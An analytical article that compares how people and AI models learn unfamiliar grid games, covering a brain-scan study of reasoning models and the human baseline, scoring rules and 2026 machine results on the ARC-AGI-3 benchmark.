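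The 32 participants each played nine levels of six games. Later levels added new objects and effects. Each level lasted 60 seconds and restarted after every win or loss. The next level then began whether or not the player had won. Everyone played the same five games, but the sixth was Plaque Attack for 11 people and Avoid George for the other 21. Botos and colleagues count these two sets of six as twelve games, although they include only seven different titles.

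At each step, a model received text listing each object's colour and position, what the model was carrying and its score. It could also read the full record of its play, including its earlier reasoning. To reach the next level, it had to win twice in a row. A limit on the total number of steps ended runs that got stuck.

In one example, DeepSeek V3.2 played Zelda with a prompt that explained only the available actions and the reply format, not which object it controlled. It chose "up", saw that the dark blue object had moved up one square, and inferred that this was the player. After its first win, its reasoning included the hypothesis that the player had to carry the orange object to the green one. Later it stepped on a gold object and died. Its reasoning mentioned that something called gold might have been treasure, so even the name of a colour can mislead a language model.

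### Steps to the first win

The main measure is discovery, the number of steps a player takes on a level up to and including the first win. Botos and colleagues combined these counts across games and levels, then used the earth mover's distance to compare each agent's distribution with the human one. This distance treats the distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. They took logarithms of the step counts first, so the distance depends on the ratios between counts.

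Suppose people need 20, 50 and 100 steps on three levels, and an agent needs 40, 100 and 200. Each human count has to be doubled to match the agent's, so the distance is ln 2, or about 0.69. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, but most of its figures fit natural logarithms. On that assumption, a distance of 0.28 means the agent's counts typically differ from people's by a factor of 1.3, and 3.07 means a factor of about 22.

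| Player | Discovery distance from people | Levels solved | Median steps per repeat win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 75% | 32 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) to 0.65 (DeepSeek V4-Flash) | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | Not given in the main results | 40 |

The discovery distance leaves out levels that a player never solved, so a small distance means only that a model's wins took about as many steps as people's. Qwen3.5-9B solved 12 of 108 levels, yet its distance is smaller than EMPA's. DeepSeek V4-Flash has the largest distance of the eight models, although it solved more levels than all but one of them.

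EMPA's distance is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix. In the appendix, EMPA's median number of steps to the first win ranges from 127 to 455 depending on the game, while people's ranges from 46 to 124. EMPA takes 1.7 to 7.5 times as many steps as people across the seven games, but a distance of 0.49 implies a typical ratio of only 1.6. The appendix calls the agent "EMPA 2.0", so the two sets of figures may describe different versions. The finding that most reasoning models are closer to people than EMPA will remain uncertain until someone explains the difference.

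The figure for EfficientZero depends on whether warm-up practice is counted. This agent learns to predict what will happen next and uses its predictions to plan. It first trained on three easier warm-up levels for each game, and the distance of 3.22 includes those steps. The appendix appears to leave them out, and its medians for EfficientZero range from 31 to 408 steps. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from practice before the first real level.

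The gap between people and DDQN is more robust. Botos and colleagues corrected seven errors in the program used in the earlier brain study, one of which limited random exploration to two of the six possible actions. They also tuned DDQN separately for each game. It was still far slower than people, so poor programming probably doesn't explain the gap.

### How many levels each player solved

People solved 1,303 of 1,728 levels (75%), counting each person's attempt at each level separately. The best reasoning model by this measure was DeepSeek V3.2, which solved 70 of 108 (65%). DeepSeek V4-Flash solved 59% and the largest Qwen model 55%. DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose discovery times were closest to people's, was not in the top three.

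The human figure isn't directly comparable with the models' figures because people who failed a level moved on after 60 seconds and could still win the next one. A model that failed a level never reached the remaining levels, but those still count toward its total of 108 levels.

The appendix gives much higher rates for the models, from 50% to 87%, and 76% for people. These rates would make sense if the appendix counts only the levels each model reached. Qwen3.5-9B solved 12 levels, and if each of its twelve games ended at a level it couldn't pass, it reached 24 and solved exactly half. By the appendix's count, four of the models did better than people. But this count has the opposite bias, because a model that gets stuck early never attempts the later levels, which are often harder. We can't tell from either count who would solve more levels if every player attempted all of them.

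The total of 108 would also result from a single run of each game, in which case one bad run could noticeably lower a model's result. The paper also gives conflicting success rates for people on Plaque Attack, 49% in the main text and 86% in the appendix.

The models needed their reasoning. When the researchers switched it off and left only observations and actions in the record, the models solved 13% to 31% of levels, with DeepSeek V3.2 falling from 65% to 18%. The paper describes this collapse as uniform, but Qwen3.5-9B must have been an exception, since it had solved only 11% with reasoning. The test also doesn't show whether the models benefited more from thinking before each move or from rereading their earlier thoughts.

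### Winning a second time

Someone who understands a level after winning it once should be able to win again quickly. Botos and colleagues call this second stage "execution". People needed a median of 32 steps for each repeat win, and the reasoning models needed 45 to 88. EMPA and EfficientZero were close to people, at 34 and 40.

The researchers read the models' reasoning and concluded that repetition was the main cause. For example, a model that tried a locked door before fetching the key might repeat the whole route on its next attempt, even if its reasoning had already stated that it only needed to get the key and then go to the door. The smaller models also failed to adjust when other characters moved differently the second time. Agents also tend to repeat known strategies in text games with hidden rules.

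Repetition can't explain the whole gap, though. It became less common as the Qwen models got larger, and the DeepSeek models showed almost none of it. Yet every model's median was at least 45, so the DeepSeek models must have taken extra steps for other reasons. Part of the gap could come from the levels themselves, since people and models did not win the same ones, and people's repeat wins include some levels that took a single key press.

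A model that repeated a successful route may still have understood the game. It only had to win twice in a row to advance, so a long route that had already worked was a safe choice. People were timed, which gave them a reason to be quick.

### Unequal conditions

People saw coloured squares on a screen, while the models received lists of coordinates. The lists gave every position exactly, but the models had to work out the layout of walls and passages. It is unclear whether this difference helped people or the models.

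The main results, shown in the table above, also come from a prompt that described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. Botos and colleagues tested two other prompts, one without these hints and one that gave the true rules.

The time limit is a larger problem. People had 60 seconds for a whole level, including the time they spent thinking, while DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 12,115 characters of reasoning before its first move in Zelda without using any steps. Someone who needed 90 seconds to work out a level also has no first win on record, so the human distribution contains fewer high step counts than it would have without the limit.

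For some comparisons, the researchers trimmed the human records to fit the models' protocol. They ignored attempts after two consecutive wins and ended a person's game at the first level without two wins in a row. A person who first won after 55 seconds had almost no time for a second win, so their trimmed record ends at that level even if they understood it.

Botos and colleagues report that the reasoning models advanced through the levels at a rate comparable to people's, reaching an average level of four to six within 1,600 steps. The trimming probably makes people look worse, because they didn't know they needed two wins in a row and might otherwise have played more cautiously after the first.

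The researchers acknowledge several of these problems and recommend that future experiments require people to master each level before moving on. That would be a considerable improvement, especially if people also had no time limit. The discovery results are good evidence that reasoning models can find the rules of some new games in about as few steps as people, but the study can't establish whether people or models are better overall.

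### Predicting brain activity

The brain scans measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect and noisy sign of activity in each part of the brain. In their original study, Tomov and colleagues looked for signs of rule learning like EMPA's and found that the brain's representation of a game's rules became briefly stronger when those rules needed updating. Their results suggest that information then flowed from the front of the brain towards regions further back.

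Botos and colleagues asked whether activity inside a reasoning model could predict activity in a player's brain. At each point in a person's game, they gave the model a text version of what that person saw and recorded its internal activity before it produced any output. They used two-thirds of the levels to fit a statistical model that predicts the brain signal from this activity, then tested it on the rest. They included key presses, elapsed time and the identity of the game and level as separate predictors, so that information already in these was not attributed to the reasoning model's activity. This analysis covered 21 people and seven models.

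The strongest models' predictions correlated with the actual signal at about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas, where they did best. EfficientZero stayed below 0.015. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal. Low values are common in such studies, and some research on people listening to stories has found similar ones.

Researchers normally show people the same thing more than once to estimate how much of the signal can be predicted. That wasn't possible here because people's games diverged too quickly. In one level of Bait, 14 of 21 people had made a unique sequence of moves by the fifth step.

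Several controls help to explain what the models were predicting:

- Untrained networks with the same design did much worse. The trained ones had correlations 6.4 to 6.9 times as high, so the result depends on what they learned in training.
- Shuffling the order of the network's internal states also reduced accuracy, which shows that the predictions depended on what was happening at each moment.
- Changing how much help the prompt gave made little difference, even when it contained the true rules.
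- Cutting the record of earlier play to half or a tenth of its length had little effect.

The last two controls suggest that the predictions don't come from knowledge of the rules. If they did, supplying the rules or removing most of the evidence for them would have made more difference. Botos and colleagues conclude that the models' internal activity resembles people's in how it represents the current situation, and that the result doesn't extend to learning or planning. The predictions were best in visual areas, which also fits this conclusion.

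The reasoning models' lead over EMPA is similarly limited. The researchers represented EMPA by a list of numbers that encoded the rules it had inferred, but not how it explored or planned. This list is unlikely to predict much activity in visual areas, because it describes the rules rather than what is on the screen.

The best player was also not the best predictor of brain activity. Qwen3.5-35B, a medium-sized model, predicted brain activity better than the largest DeepSeek models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro's discovery times were more like people's. The brain results therefore can't show which model learns most like a person.

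### Inferring rules from recorded play

Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026), in *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, tested rule inference separately from exploration and planning. They gave language models records of play from nine VGDL games and asked them to write the rules. The models either wrote the VGDL code directly or worked out what caused what before writing it. In blind evaluations, descriptions produced by the second method were preferred in up to 81% of comparisons.

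That result compares two ways of using a language model and includes no human baseline. People could attempt the same task by watching recorded games and describing the rules. This would show whether they are better than models at inferring the rules from the same evidence, with no difference in time pressure, controls or choice of experiments.

All eight models in *Reason to Play* have open weights. There seem to be no published results on these games for the leading closed models of late 2026, which may well find the rules in fewer steps or waste fewer moves afterwards.

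## ARC-AGI-3: how the human baseline was measured

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses turn-based games. Its human study gave newcomers up to half an hour per game, compared with 60 seconds per level in the brain-scanner study. The newcomers' move counts set the human baseline for the benchmark's score, RHAE.

### What a player sees

Each game is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Games have four-character codes such as ls20 and bp35, and the designers keep the descriptive names private because a name could reveal the goal.

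The levels of a game build on each other. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets. The third level adds a second mirror line that the player can move, and pieces that the player has to select. The first level of every game is a deliberately easy tutorial. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries, whereas the designers' general limit for levels was once in 10,000.

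*ARC-AGI-3* limits the games to what psychologists call core knowledge: the idea that objects persist and collide, simple geometry such as symmetry and enclosure, intuitive physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. It forbids letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". Games must also differ from existing video games and from one another. The team considered two games likely to be too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

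These rules remove many familiar cues, but people still draw on their gaming experience. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In 37 of 144 completed games, the player compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One person playing bp35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one.

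ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25 of them, which contain 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026), and keeps the other 110 private for official tests and its competition. The public games are designed to be easier for both people and machines.

### The test sessions

ARC Prize tested members of the public several times a week at a centre in San Francisco. It did not select them for any special skill or tell them that the games were related to AI. Participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Staff prompted players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and the attempt ended after 30.

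This was first-run play, in which participants could not return to a completed level but could restart the current one at any time. Some people worked out a solution and then restarted the level to carry it out more neatly. It is unclear whether this improved their counts. *Tycho* (2026), which describes an agent built for these games, reports that an agent's restart counts as one action and does not reset the count for the level. If ARC Prize counted human moves in the same way, restarting made these players' counts worse.

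*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's post *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published with the replays in April 2026, reports 458 participants. Neither source explains the difference. It could come from excluding some sessions, but that is a guess.

ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a small group who rushed through the games, abandoning hard ones to look for easy ones. This was a sensible way to earn more, because participants were paid $5 for each game they finished and nothing for one they nearly finished, though the designers attributed it to a misreading of the payment rule. Other participants may have done the same thing less conspicuously. Half of all unsuccessful attempts ended within 5.9 minutes, at least 14 minutes before anyone would have prompted the player to stop.

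An attempt also had to include more than 30 actions to count, so the data leave out people who gave up almost at once. Both exclusions probably raise the success rate. They are reasonable for measuring what people can do when they try, but they make the data less representative of everyone who started a game. The early departures lower the success rate, because some of those players might have finished with more patience or a better reason to continue.

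About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level without help from each other. When a game failed, the developers watched the replays to see where people got stuck, then revised it or dropped it.

### How RHAE turns move counts into a score

For each completed level, the score compares the human baseline count, h, with the agent's count, a:

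level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The game score is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on:

game score = (sum of level number × level score) / (sum of all level numbers)

The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

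Suppose a game has five levels with human counts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. An agent completes the first three in 10, 40 and 30 actions and fails the fourth, so it never sees the fifth. Its level scores are 1, (20/40)² = 0.25, 1, 0 and 0, and its game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 4.5 / 15 = 30%

With perfect play on those three levels, it could have scored at most 6/15, or 40%.

The designers score levels separately because levels differ in length. In the game vc33, the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first takes fewer than five, so a small delay on the sixth would otherwise outweigh the player's entire performance on the first. They give later levels more weight because a player can sometimes pass an early one by luck, and because later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. They square the ratio because an agent that needs twice as many actions as people would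 otherwise get half marks, which they consider too generous. The cap prevents an agent from using a two-action shortcut through a 20-action level to make up for poor play everywhere else.

The idea of scoring by actions came partly from the study of EMPA by Tsividis and colleagues, described earlier, which ARC Prize credits in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, its account of the 2025 trial version. *ARC-AGI-3* also cites a measure from robot navigation that multiplies success by the directness of the route. ARC Prize added the squaring and the level weights to its scoring software later, on 9 March 2026, shortly before the launch.

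momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that squaring makes the score good at distinguishing players close to the human baseline but poor at distinguishing those far below it. An agent that takes five times as many actions as people on every level scores 4%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The second is half as efficient as the first, but they look nearly the same on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%.

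Official runs also stop when an agent has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4%. That is true for the level itself, but the agent also can't play any later levels, which carry more weight.

### Where the cap applies

*ARC-AGI-3* gives 115% as the highest possible level score in its text, but its printed formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of 132%.

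The text is right. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio before capping the level score at 1.15. Han and colleagues and *Tycho* both give the same formula for the official scoring program. An agent therefore reaches the maximum with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The printed formula would require 13% fewer and give a larger bonus.

The bonus can offset a weak level elsewhere in the same game. In a five-level game, an agent with 115% on the first four levels needs only 70% on the fifth for a game score of 100%, so it can take about 19% more actions there than the baseline. With a maximum of 132%, it could take about 68% more. A score of 100% therefore no longer means that a machine at least matched the baseline on every level, as it did under the old cap of 100% per level. ARC Prize's April post still interprets the score that way,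 although the same post announces the new cap.

### From the second-best player to the median

At launch, the baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players. ARC Prize left out the best result so that an exceptional run would not set the standard, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

That was not enough, because in at least one level an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution. Suppose a level has two identical doors, and the player needs 10 actions to solve it through one and 14 through the other. Ten people play equally well, and five of them pick the better door. The second-best count is then 10, so a player who picks the other door scores (10/14)² = 51% only because of bad luck.

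On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player on each level (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). When an even number of people completed the level, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players. In the example, that is the sixth-fastest player, who needed 14 actions, so an unlucky choice no longer lowers the score.

ARC Prize raised the cap from 100% to 115% on the same day. Under the old cap, someone who was far faster than the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%. ARC Prize estimates that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

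The new baseline changes nothing on levels that only two or three people completed, because the second-best player is also the median by this rule. Going by the number of people who finished them, the final levels of at least five public games are in this group. Final levels carry the most weight, so a good part of the score in those games still depends on how one person happened to play.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

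ARC Prize's main claim is that people can solve 100% of the games, while the best AI models scored below 1% at launch. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize removed or changed every game that fell short of this, so the figure was certain to be 100%.

Replays of the 25 public games show that players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The figure is 45% without lp85, which has 54 plays, far more than any other game. The completion rate ranges from 2 of 14 in bp35 to 10 of 10 in r11l, and in 15 of the 25 games most players did not finish.

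Requiring at least two of ten newcomers to finish a game is a low bar. If each newcomer had a one-in-five chance of finishing, the game would still pass with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 62%.

The baseline has a similar limitation, since the count for each level comes only from people who completed it. If 14 people start a game and two finish it, the baseline for the last level is the slower finisher's count. So a score of 100% roughly matches a typical successful player, and people as a group would score lower.

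ARC Prize hasn't published an average RHAE for its participants, but the cap on scores for unfinished games limits how high it could be. In bp35, for example, someone who completes eight of the nine levels can score at most 36/45, or 80%. ARC Prize lists the number of levels completed in the ten best plays of each game. Even if every other unfinished play got the highest score possible for an unfinished game, and everyone got full marks for efficiency, the average over the 25 games would be about 64%.

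The true figure must be lower, because not all successful players are efficient. If three people complete a level in 10, 20 and 40 actions, the baseline is 20 and their scores are 115%, 100% and 25%, which average 80%. Momom2 estimated from the graphs in *ARC-AGI-3*, with help from the AI model Claude, that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. The upper part of that range is impossible for the public games, but the lower part looks plausible.

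Criticism of the "100%" label for humans is fair, because readers may picture an ordinary person finishing every game, and the replays show that ordinary people finish fewer than half. But Momom2 goes too far in calling the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to get the result they wanted. ARC Prize published its rules and the replays, and even a human average of 40% would have been at least 80 times the best machine score at launch.

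The same ambiguity affected the earlier benchmarks in the series. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a set of public ARC puzzles. ARC Prize preferred to emphasise that 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to each. The average describes how people usually do, while the 99% figure shows only that the puzzles make sense to people. A designer needs to establish this before attributing a machine's failures to the machine rather than the puzzles.

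All of this concerns the public games. Official scores come from the private games, which are harder for people too. ARC Prize has not released replays of the private games, but the typical newcomer probably finishes an even smaller share of them.

### Where people get stuck

People completed 1,614 levels in 340 sessions on the public games, an average of just under five per session. The games have between six and ten levels, and where people stopped varied widely from game to game. The table combines ARC Prize's counts with the baseline totals listed by Han and colleagues. Each total is the sum of the baselines for all of a game's levels, so it may not match any actual player's count.

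| Game | Finished | Baseline actions, all levels | How far the others got |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 233 | Everyone finished |
| cd82 | 8 of 11 | 171 | Two of six levels at most |
| m0r0 | 7 of 11 | 1,107 | From five of six levels down to one or none |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 208 | Three of six levels at most |
| lf52 | 4 of 11 | 1,339 | Four people completed nine of ten levels, the other three at most one |
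| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 730 | Two completed five or six of seven levels, the other five at most one |
| bp35 | 2 of 14 | 651 | Four completed eight of nine levels, and at least four more completed six or seven |

In cd82, everyone who completed the third level went on to finish the game. ARC Prize concludes that the difficulty is in working out how the game works at the start. The pattern in ka59 is similar but more severe, with half the players completing one level or none. In bp35, most people understood enough to complete at least six levels, but so many of them stopped near the end that the game has the lowest finishing rate of all. bp35 is probably not the hardest game to understand, though its finishing rate alone would suggest that it is.

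The number of actions a game takes is a poor guide to its difficulty. The typical successful player completes ft09 in about 200 actions, yet most people fail it. Most people finish m0r0, even though it takes more than five times as many actions.

The replays show where people stopped but not what they were thinking. Liu and colleagues' recordings help with that, although their study differed from ARC Prize's. They recruited 64 people online, required them to pass a practice game first, and allowed up to an hour per game. They asked for detailed commentary rather than speed, and analysed only games that the player finished. Their participants averaged about 950 actions a game, against about 685 for the official baseline, so they probably played less efficiently than ARC Prize's successful players.

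Some difficulties were with the controls. A person playing lf52 clicked repeatedly without finding out how to move objects along the tracks, then discovered that the arrow keys moved them. A similar obstacle could have stopped three people so early in ARC Prize's sessions. Other difficulties came from hidden connections between objects. In lp85, someone planned to place an orange object first and a yellow one second, but moving the yellow object also displaced the orange one, so they had to start the plan again.

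Failed plans were much more common than false beliefs. Liu and colleagues counted 1,002 attempts that did not do what the player intended, but only 15 cases of a player settling on a wrong rule. Players also said 79 times that they did not understand a rule and could not suggest one, and 57 times they had not worked out the level's goal. The count of wrong rules is probably too low, because people don't voice every belief. Players recovered from 916 of the 1,002 failed attempts, but that rate is weak evidence about people in general, because the data exclude anyone who failed to recover and gave up.

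### How much of the play is exploration

*ARC-AGI-3* proposes a simple way to measure exploration. It compares the best first-run result with the fewest actions that someone who already understands the game needs to finish it. The difference should be the number of actions spent finding out how the game works.

That comparison probably understates how many actions most people use to explore, because the best first-run result combines the fastest player's run on each level. It therefore reflects the luckiest and most perceptive moments of about ten people. The comparison also counts every extra action as exploration, including those caused by clumsy planning.

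Liu and colleagues instead looked at the purpose of each stretch of play. They had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the actions using the player's commentary and the state of the game. One of the researchers checked 30 stretches and agreed with all the labels.

| Purpose | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| Reaching a goal or subgoal | 47.2% |
| Both at once | 28.4% |
| Gathering information | 9.1% |
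| Not in any of these groups | 15.3% |

More than a third of the actions were therefore at least partly exploratory, but fewer than one in ten served only to gather information. People mostly learned while trying to win. For instance, a player in cn04 joined shapes together to "try and see what happens". This might have solved the level, and would show which shapes fit even if it didn't.

About half of the actions people took to find information tested a specific idea. For example, one player in sc25 guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, drew it, and checked where the character ended up. Another 41% of these actions explored something unfamiliar without a specific idea in mind, and 10% followed up a surprise. Later in sc25, the same player landed somewhere unexpected, tried other patterns, and came to suspect that the character's size mattered.

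Liu and colleagues catalogued the rules of every game, then noted when each rule first took effect and when the player first showed that they understood it. Players usually showed understanding well after a rule first took effect, with an average gap of about 91 actions. They understood only 4% of the rules before seeing them work. In tu93, for example, one player recognised the green end point as the goal and headed for it.

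After players showed that they understood every main rule of a level, they needed another 95 actions on average to finish it. This figure is rough because only 228 of the 1,057 completed levels had enough commentary for the calculation. Still, it suggests that people use a large share of their actions in these games to plan and carry out a solution, after the learning that the benchmark is chiefly meant to measure.

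## ARC-AGI-3: how machines went from under 1% to the human baseline

Between March and November 2026, the best official machine score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 100%. Better models account for part of the rise, but scores also depended heavily on what a model could remember between moves. ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about how much memory a fair test should provide.

### The 2025 preview

ARC Prize first tested the format on six games, in a competition from 18 July to 19 August 2025. Entrants could study three of the games, and their programs then played the three hidden ones. StochasticGoose, by the team Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58% and completed 18 levels, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. It was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, so it wasted fewer moves than a random player.

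*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the third-placed entry, a program that does no learning. It keeps a map of every screen it has seen and the actions it has tried on each. It clicks on things that look like buttons first, then heads for the nearest screen with an untried action. It completed 12 levels of the hidden games in the official run, where a bug sometimes trapped it in a loop, and a median of 16 in later runs. The best entry based on a language model completed five. Random play completed six with the same limit of 4,000 moves per game.

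Such programs mostly relied on search, which was feasible because a run allowed up to 96,000 moves on a single game. Official runs of the launched benchmark stop at five times the human baseline on each level, which leaves little room for this approach. The preview score therefore can't be compared with the later ones. StochasticGoose's 12.58% is also not the share of levels it completed, since the 18 levels it completed were at least 60% of the total in the hidden games.

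### From launch to November 2026

The official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize keeps secret but has to send to AI companies' servers when it tests their models. The models play through a harness, the software that passes a model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The standard harness includes no tools, and at launch its prompt was little more than a statement that the model was playing a game and should win. A provider adapter instead uses the model company's own methods for managing memory.

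| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures appear in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the two standard-harness scores for November, so Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably came from an adapter. Of the two November models, Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but lower with an adapter.

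The test conditions also changed. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize reworded the standard prompt to invite models to leave themselves notes, as it announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It tested Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort because time was short.

### How the early models failed

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff used AI tools to compare 160 replays with written solutions, then checked the findings by hand. The models usually noticed what an action did but failed to build on it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture.

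The models also mistook games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about matching keys, as if it were the bat-and-ball game Breakout. People make such analogies too, but one player who thought an object was a Mario pipe soon dropped the idea.

Winning one level didn't always help a model with the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves, even though it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking targets and never recovered.

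ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 settled on confident but wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 considered many theories, including correct ones, without committing to any. But some of GPT-5.5's trouble may have come from the harness, because a model that can't see its earlier reasoning will find it hard to stick to a theory.

### What the harness threw away

When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short replies that accompanied them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A screen takes about 4,000 characters as text, so the record held roughly 43 screens, while the typical successful player needs about 50 moves for the sixth level of vc33 alone.

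Suppose a model in this harness works out on move 10 that a certain tile rotates a key, and plans to use the tile twice before going to the door. On move 11, its input shows that the key has turned, but it has to work out the reason for turning it again unless it wrote the plan in its reply. By move 60, its input no longer includes the screen on which it discovered the tile.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company changed both conditions. The model also wrote only a sixth as much text. Retained reasoning kept the model's private thinking in the record, and compaction summarized old material instead of deleting it.

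OpenAI also used the published human replays to estimate that the average tester scored 48%, which is consistent with the limits that can be calculated from those replays. With its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scored much closer to an average newcomer than to the 100% baseline, which is based only on people who completed each level.

OpenAI published only the combined effect of its two changes. Han and colleagues tested their own harness, VISTA, with the same model and games, and give a more detailed breakdown. Each row below adds one feature to those above it.

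| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with screens as text | 13.3% |
| Screens as images | 47.3% |
| Higher limits on moves and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8% |
| Two files for notes, and advice to build a compact model of the game | 70.1% |
| Every past screen stored for the model to look up | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.0% |

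Switching from text to images produced the largest gain, which Han and colleagues take as evidence that it matters for a model to see the game. But in the complete harness, text worked about as well as images. Images may have helped at first mainly by saving space. An image takes up about 308 tokens (the units of text or image data that a model processes) and a text screen about 4,000, so a model that sees images can keep many more past screens in memory. The second-largest gain, from storing every screen, also involved memory.

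### GPT-6 Astra with and without the adapter

By September, ARC Prize was testing models under both conditions. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter preserves its reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games:

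| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning greatly improved the standard score but barely changed the score with the adapter. More reasoning also lowered the cost, because the model finished games in fewer moves. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences among the adapter scores may be due to chance. All eight runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so it is unclear whether every model has played with the same budget.

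Retained reasoning may not be the main reason for the adapter's advantage. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. At that setting, it presumably produces little private reasoning to retain. The continuous record and the summaries could explain the result, or the model may have reasoned in its visible replies.

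Astra used fewer moves than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That figure must cover either the adapter runs or only the levels Astra completed, since an agent that beat the median on 96% of all levels would score far above 62.7%. Scores are capped at 100%, so they can't measure how far the strongest agents have moved past the baseline.

ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. In July, Opus 5 had similarly put games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Neither model had a program that directed it to do this.

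### Whose ability does a harness measure?

ARC Prize objects to harnesses built for the benchmark because their scores partly reflect the skill of their builders. Someone who knows the games can write strategies into the harness, choose helpful tools or train a model on thousands of imitations. The resulting score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a problem nobody had prepared it for. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the ideal machine player to a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the games.

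ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using the games ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One from Duke University let the model run Python code to search its own history. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with and without it. ARC Prize concludes that success with an engineered harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

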